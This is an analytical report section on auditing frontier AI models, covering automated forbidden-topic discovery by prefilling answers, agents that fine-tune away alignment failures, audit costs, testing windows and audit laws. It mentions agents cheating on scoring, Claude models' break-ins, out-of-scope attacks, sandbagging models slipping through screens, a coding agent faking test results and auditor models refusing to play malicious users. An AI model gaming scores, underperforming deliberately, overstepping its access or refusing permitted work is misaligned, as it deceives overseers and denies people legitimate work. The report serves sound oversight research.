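The models in AuditBench have known flaws, but an auditor of a real model may not know what to look for. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tried to find every topic that a model refuses to discuss. Their program works like a web crawler, which follows links from page to page:

1. It asks the model about a sensitive topic and writes the opening words of the answer, for example that the full list of forbidden topics includes the following. The model then continues the list.
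2. It takes up to ten terms from the list and removes any it already has.
3. For each new term, it has the model write six requests and then answer them. If the model refuses at least half the time, the program records the term as forbidden.
4. It picks one of the recorded terms at random and asks about that.

The researchers tested the program on Tulu 3, a model whose safety training is public and teaches it to refuse 36 topics. With a budget of 1,000 prompts, the program found 30 of these topics according to the detailed results, or 31 according to the abstract. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 and took fewer prompts.

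The crawler was more useful on a version of DeepSeek-R1, where it found topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that the simple question had not revealed. The company Perplexity had retrained this model to remove the censorship, and testing with a fixed set of questions had detected none. But when Rager and colleagues crawled a compressed copy of Perplexity's model, they found refusals that still followed the party's positions. A company that tests the full model and then serves a compressed one to save money could miss such refusals.

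Such a search is cheap. If each prompt involved 500 tokens read and 500 written (invented figures), 1,000 prompts would cost $45 even at the 2025 price of Claude Opus 4.1. But the program looks only for topics the model refuses to discuss, and refusals are easy to recognise. It would not detect a faked test report. It also requires permission to write the opening words of the model's answer, which not every developer gives.

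Rager and colleagues also tested whether skipping its private reasoning caused DeepSeek's model to refuse questions. In 96 per cent of the refusals in their sample, the model had ended its reasoning as soon as it began. But when the researchers forced it to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. Skipped reasoning was therefore a good sign of a refusal but had little effect by itself, at least on harmless questions.

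### Fixing a failure without explaining it

Automated researchers can also try to repair a model. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used an agent to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias through fine-tuning. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) tried this on a larger scale. They gave each of ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, to a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and shared their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and each team worked for up to 48 hours.

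The researchers scored each method by how much of the remaining problem it removed:

**share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)**

If training raised the share of questions a model answered honestly from 60 to 90 per cent, the method closed 75 per cent of the gap. Each failure had three to five such tests, and the combined score was zero if the model failed to improve on any of them. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's abilities in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

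For all ten failures, the leading method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Most improvements also appeared in conversations run with Petri, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. On the seven failures the researchers covered, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat.

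An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. Training 150 methods for half an hour each would add about $190, at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier for an older processor. Excluding the cost of scoring the results, an automated search would therefore cost about as much as eight hours of one researcher's work.

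In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours creating training examples for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best resulting model scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit of the ten failures, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the score on this audit, so the result may not extend to failures the audit leaves out.

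None of this required the agents to find out why a model failed. In the billing case, the faulty reward signal could stay in place and spoil the next model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Their paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, but the blog version's title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, is broader. The narrower title is more accurate, because the agents cannot work on a failure without a test for it.

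### Who checks the auditor?

Automated auditors make mistakes, and so do the models that grade them. If a grader wrongly accepted 1 per cent of false candidates, an investigator that submitted ten false ones would still pass about 10 per cent of the time. (The error rate is invented.)

Agents can also exploit errors in scoring. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. None of the methods that the researchers reported as their best came from cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the work and decided which attempts counted as cheating, so it might have failed to flag tricks that it treated as acceptable when doing the work.

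The same problem arises when Claude audits Claude, or when METR has GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of an attack that Sol took part in. A different company's model might help, although models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, warns that agents may make errors unlike human ones, which reviewers would find harder to spot. Some auditor models refuse to play a malicious user, or play one half-heartedly, and *ANCHOR* warns that this makes the target look safer than it is.

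Results on planted flaws may also be too optimistic. Boyer notes that when Anthropic's investigator examined real models, it found ways to make them produce harmful content but missed subtler behaviour such as blackmail. The red-teaming agent did find that Claude Opus 4 tended to drift into blissful, spiritual language, which nobody had planted.

The break-ins by Claude models are a more serious test. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. In its later analysis, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. The audits combined people and automated tools, so the failure doesn't show that people alone would have done better.

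In a real audit the answer is not known in advance, so somebody has to check what the automated auditor reports. At a success rate of 13 per cent, about one report in eight is correct. If an investigation takes five and a half hours at $4 an hour, eight investigations cost $176. If a person needs an hour to check each report, at $150 an hour, checking all eight costs $1,200, nearly seven times as much. The $4 figure is from the August study, and a different investigator could cost more. Better investigators would reduce both costs, but a person would still have to read the reports on models with no serious flaw.

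### Cheaper models and longer tasks

Falling prices help most with short tests. The August study could try about 150 methods per failure because each took half an hour to train and the tests were quick. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably.

Testing 150 possible fixes would cost about $1.2 million if each test cost the roughly $7,900 worked out earlier for catching a behaviour as common as GPT-5.6 Sol's out-of-scope attacks. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which fixes will work, so that researchers run expensive tests only on the most promising ones.

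Prices may fall fast enough to make up for some of this. AISI's rough extrapolation is that a task that takes a person a week needs about a thousand times as many tokens as one that takes an hour. At Cottier's slowest estimate, a ninefold fall in prices each year, it would take a little over three years to cancel that increase, and at the fastest about a year. But auditors may not see much of the saving, because they always need the newest models.

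The illustrative $724,000 budget for root-cause work includes $156,000 for 26 person-weeks of rereading the runs and searching the records. If agents did all of this and a person spent six weeks checking their work, at a cost of $36,000, the auditors would save $120,000, or about a sixth of the budget, before paying for the agents. Model fees of $120,000 would cancel that saving, and METR's investigators used an estimated $400,000 in credits at OpenAI, more than three times that amount.

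## How deep to audit: budgets, testing time and who pays

Automated auditors have not yet made deep audits cheap, so somebody still has to decide which models deserve one. A simple rule compares the price of the extra depth with the harm it would prevent on average. A deeper audit is worth paying for when:

**chance of a dangerous flaw × gain in detection × loss averted > extra cost**

The gain in detection is the share of dangerous flaws that the deep audit finds, minus the share that the cheap one finds.

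Suppose a deep audit costs $550,000 more than a cheap one, the gap between the middle of the published estimate for an AAL-1 audit and the bottom of the estimate for AAL-2. Suppose also that one model in a hundred has a dangerous flaw, and that the cheap audit finds 40 per cent of such flaws and the deep one 70 per cent. These last three figures are guesses. For 0.3 per cent of models (0.01 × 0.30), the deep audit would then catch a flaw that the cheap one would miss. The extra spending breaks even if each of those flaws would have caused a loss of about $183 million ($550,000 / 0.003).

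The answer depends heavily on the gain in detection, which nobody has measured for a real frontier model.

| Gain in detection | Break-even loss if 1 model in 100 has a dangerous flaw | Break-even loss if 1 in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $5.5 billion | $55 billion |
| 5 points | $1.1 billion | $11 billion |
| 10 points | $550 million | $5.5 billion |
| 30 points | $183 million | $1.8 billion |
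| 50 points | $110 million | $1.1 billion |

The experiments with planted flaws don't settle which row is right. The best tools on AuditBench raised an automated investigator's success rate by at least 13 percentage points, but they needed only black-box access. In Anthropic's auditing game, only one team worked without the training data.

A flaw that auditors find is still dangerous until the developer fixes it, which the rule also leaves out. A fix is more likely to work if somebody knows the cause. Suppose that fixes work half the time after a surface audit and 80 per cent of the time after a root-cause audit. Then the surface audit removes 20 per cent of dangerous flaws (0.4 × 0.5) and the root-cause audit removes 56 per cent (0.7 × 0.8). The gain rises to 36 percentage points, and the break-even loss falls to $153 million.

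False alarms, like those in the sandbagging game, push the other way. If the deep audit wrongly flagged an extra 5 per cent of sound models, and each false alarm delayed a release at a cost of $20 million, the false alarms would cost $990,000 on average, nearly twice as much as the audit. With the original figures for detection, the break-even loss would then be $513 million. (The false-alarm figures are invented too.)

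### A cheap screen first

Auditors can save money by testing every model cheaply and examining only the suspicious ones in depth. Perlitz and colleagues' procedure for question sets also works in stages.

The screen can also use a looser standard than a surface audit used alone. A false alarm from a stand-alone audit may delay a release, so auditors will want good evidence before they raise one. They can tolerate many more false alarms from a screen, because these only lead to a deep audit. If a looser standard flags 80 per cent of the flawed models and 30 per cent of the sound ones, about 31 per cent of all models go on to the deep audit, which finds 70 per cent of the flaws in the models it examines.

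| Policy | Average extra cost per model | Dangerous flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap audit only | None | 40% |
| Deep audit only after an alarm | $168,000 | 56% |
| Deep audit of every model | $550,000 | 70% |

On these assumptions, the two-stage audit is the best choice when a missed flaw would cost between about $105 million and $273 million. Above that range, a deep audit of every model is worth the extra $382,000.

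The weak point is the 80 per cent figure, which is an average over all kinds of flaw and may be zero for some. For example, a chat-based screen would have passed the AuditBench models whose opposition to AI regulation never showed in conversation, and even a perfect second stage would not have caught them. A model that underperforms on purpose is a worse case, because its low scores on dangerous skills would get it through the screen. The result would look clean, so nobody would notice the failure.

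Auditors can partly cover this gap by choosing some unflagged models at random for a deep audit. Choosing one in five would cost about $76,000 more per model on average and catch 14 per cent of the flaws that the screen can't detect. Auditors can also use triggers other than test scores, such as a large jump in capability, a tip-off from staff or an incident.

### How long testers get

Testing time also limits how deep an audit can go. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by the blogger miclchen, lists how long outside testers had with each model, based on developers' system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so anyone who needs a firm figure will want to check the original system card or report.

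| Model and release date | Tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
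| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to miclchen. The testing periods in the table are all shorter, and the three days for Opus 4.6 are 15 per cent of the 20.

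Many developers don't disclose how long testers had, so the list may not be representative. It also doesn't show that testing time is shrinking, although some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days instead of weeks.

Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the model's release. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided to give no formal assessment. That seems the right choice, because readers could have mistaken a hurried report with no findings for evidence that the model was safe.

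A short testing window also limits how many long runs auditors can do. If they do the runs one after another, three days are enough for four runs of 15.4 hours, the median on the UK institute's Zero Energy network. Four runs have a 23 per cent chance of revealing a behaviour as common as GPT-5.6 Sol's out-of-scope attacks. Twenty business days, with the machines running through the weekends, are enough for 43 runs and a 94 per cent chance. Auditors could do the runs in parallel instead, unless the developer limits their use of the model.

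According to Newsday (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 also gives US federal agencies up to a month to examine the most advanced systems before release, if the developer agrees. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days.

Longer audits leave less time before the next model is released. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. Root-cause work was assumed earlier to take 16 weeks, or 112 days, so auditors who started with the final version would finish at about the time its successor came out. What they learned about the training process might still apply to the successor, but their test scores probably would not. Auditors who work inside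 the company can start during training, which avoids much of this problem.

### Who chooses the auditor

Developers decide how much time and access testers get, because no rule requires them to give anyone access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". He attributes short testing windows and limited access to this dependence.

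The company also has less reason than the public to pay for a deep audit, because others may bear much of the loss. In the first example, the deep audit was worth its price once the potential loss reached $183 million. For a developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the loss, that threshold would be $1.83 billion. Lawsuits could increase the developer's share. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

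If the developer also picks the auditor, it can compare bids. A thorough auditor charges more, takes longer and is more likely to find something that delays the release. An auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be quick and undemanding, even if nobody asks for a favourable result.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the financial crash of 2008. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If an agency's employee doubted that the bundle deserved the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government certification, but any penalty for bad ratings would come years later, while being strict would lose them customers at once.

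Scholl criticises a plan for licensed private verifiers promoted by the non-profit Fathom. The plan resembles an earlier proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic. The government would set outcome-based safety standards and license independent organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers that chose to join would get partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence.

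The case for the plan is that it separates technical questions from political ones and gives competing verifiers a reason to invent better tests, which a government department might struggle to do as quickly. Scholl replies that verifiers would instead compete on speed and price, and do no more than the standard required. Assigning auditors at random would stop developers shopping around, but he argues that it would also remove the competition meant to produce better tests.

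Scholl's objection to random assignment is probably too strong. The licensing body could test verifiers on models with planted flaws and assign more work to those that find more flaws and raise fewer false alarms. Verifiers would then compete for the licensing body's approval and have no need to please developers. Results on planted flaws may not carry over to real ones, but they would be closer to a measure of safety than price is.

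A government could also do the deepest audits itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. Public bodies were more involved where the possible harm was severe, the risks uncertain, the information sensitive and the companies' claims expensive to verify. In aviation they help develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it, while for radio devices they mostly supervise private auditors. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially those with grey-box or white-box access. They suggest that private firms could do black-box tests, security audits and governance audits more efficiently.

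This could require hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. The study describes who audits what but does not measure which arrangements catch the most faults.

### Paying without choosing

Many evaluators depend on donors, which keeps them independent of developers but makes their income unpredictable. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded to promote frontier audits, does not conduct audits itself. It had raised $7.5 million by January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that its goal was $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $460,000 per person per year.

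AVERI's donors include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer, which both have an interest in a market for audits. Brundage told Kahn that insurers, investors and large customers could start demanding audits. An insurer might be a stricter client than the developer, because it pays when things go wrong. But it would focus most on the losses its policies cover, and those policies may exclude the largest catastrophes.

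Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that leading developers pay into a common fund. Each might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate would come to roughly $10 million to $50 million per developer. An independent non-profit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors, who would move to a different company after a set period. Even a $10 million contribution would pay for ten AAL-2 audits a year at the lowest published price.

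The fund removes auditors' reason to please a particular client, but developers would still be the main contributors and could threaten to leave. This is a serious weakness because Koivula and Tlaie want developers to set up the fund voluntarily at first. A compulsory levy would be safer. Stein and colleagues suggest a mix of public money and industry fees.

### What laws and pledges require

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers when it passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that skips the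 audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation, so the first fine could be no more than the price of an AAL-2 audit.

A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates final passage gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their task. The developer may pay the auditor but may not tie the fee to the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

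The auditor's task in Illinois is narrow. The developer has to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. If the developer has promised in the framework to investigate the cause of every serious failure, the auditor can check that it did so. If it has promised only a few standard tests, it could run them and receive a clean report. An audit can therefore examine a company's records in detail without examining a model.

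California passed two related laws in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations. It expressly does not require any developer to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The organisations may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the results. The law offers less protection from lawsuits than the plan Scholl attacked, because a court may consider an audit as evidence but need not treat it as decisive.

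The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft also barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards. Neither Californian law sets a minimum depth for audits.

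The EU Code comes closer to doing so because it deals with testing time as well as access. Kahn reports that it also expects developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access. Gomez and colleagues add that developers must make somebody responsible for checking that their risk management is adequate, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Developers decide how to organise that check and can do it internally.

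The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. A company could meet its terms with anything from a short review of its monitoring to a year of embedded auditing.

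The most extensive pledges come from the developers themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

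OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are more limited. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the terms differ greatly from one assessor to another, and that METR's task is narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October.

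Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Terms quoted by Mowshowitz let Apollo disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

Even so, Apollo's assessment may come closer to a root-cause audit than anything the laws require. Apollo is asking what training rewards, which is a question about causes, and the team will have records of how OpenAI intervened in training to help answer it. METR will concentrate on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro. These assessments depend on OpenAI's continued consent. The Illinois audits will be compulsory but need not cover training.

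### The case against requiring deep audits

A fixed audit price burdens small companies most. A $1 million audit costs a developer at the Illinois revenue threshold 0.2 per cent of its revenue, but costs a start-up that earns $10 million 10 per cent. An opinion column in Financial Express warns against burdening smaller firms with compliance costs designed for technology giants. A revenue threshold avoids this, but it also exempts small companies with dangerous models. A pooled fund could pay for their audits.

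Deep access also creates a risk of theft, because every outsider who can reach the weights or the training code is another person they could be stolen from. In the first example, the deep audit caught an additional dangerous flaw in 0.3 per cent of cases. If it also added a 0.3 per cent chance of theft, and a theft did as much harm as the flaw, the benefit would disappear. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises, and the Illinois text lets developers insist on this and restrict note-taking. Gomez and colleagues suggest access that expires after a set time, and different levels of access for different auditors. The risk justifies giving auditors no more access than their question requires, but it doesn't justify keeping the training records from someone investigating a failure in training.

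The shortage of auditors may be less of an obstacle than it seems. If ten developers each released a major model every 110 days, and every release needed one root-cause investigation of 64 person-weeks, the work would take about 2,100 person-weeks a year. That is full-time work for 47 people, in a field that employs a few hundred. But few of those people can examine a model's internals or reconstruct a training run, and Kahn notes that developers often hire qualified people away with lucrative offers. A law that took effect before there were enough qualified auditors would probably produce long reports by people who didn't know where to look for the cause of a problem.

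Auditing the model more deeply may not be the best use of the money either. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of the model itself as the most expensive kind, the most disruptive to releases and the quickest to become outdated. Audits of monitoring and access controls cost less and stay valid for longer, and audits of how a company makes decisions are cheaper still. These two kinds of audit do not reveal a new capability or a bad reward signal, but they may limit the harm when one goes unnoticed.

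These objections are strongest against a law that would require a deep audit of every model, and much weaker against one that lets auditors investigate further once they have found something wrong. The Illinois act does not clearly give auditors even that power. An auditor who learned that a coding agent was faking its test results could ask whether the company had followed its own framework, but might have no right to see the code that calculated the reward.
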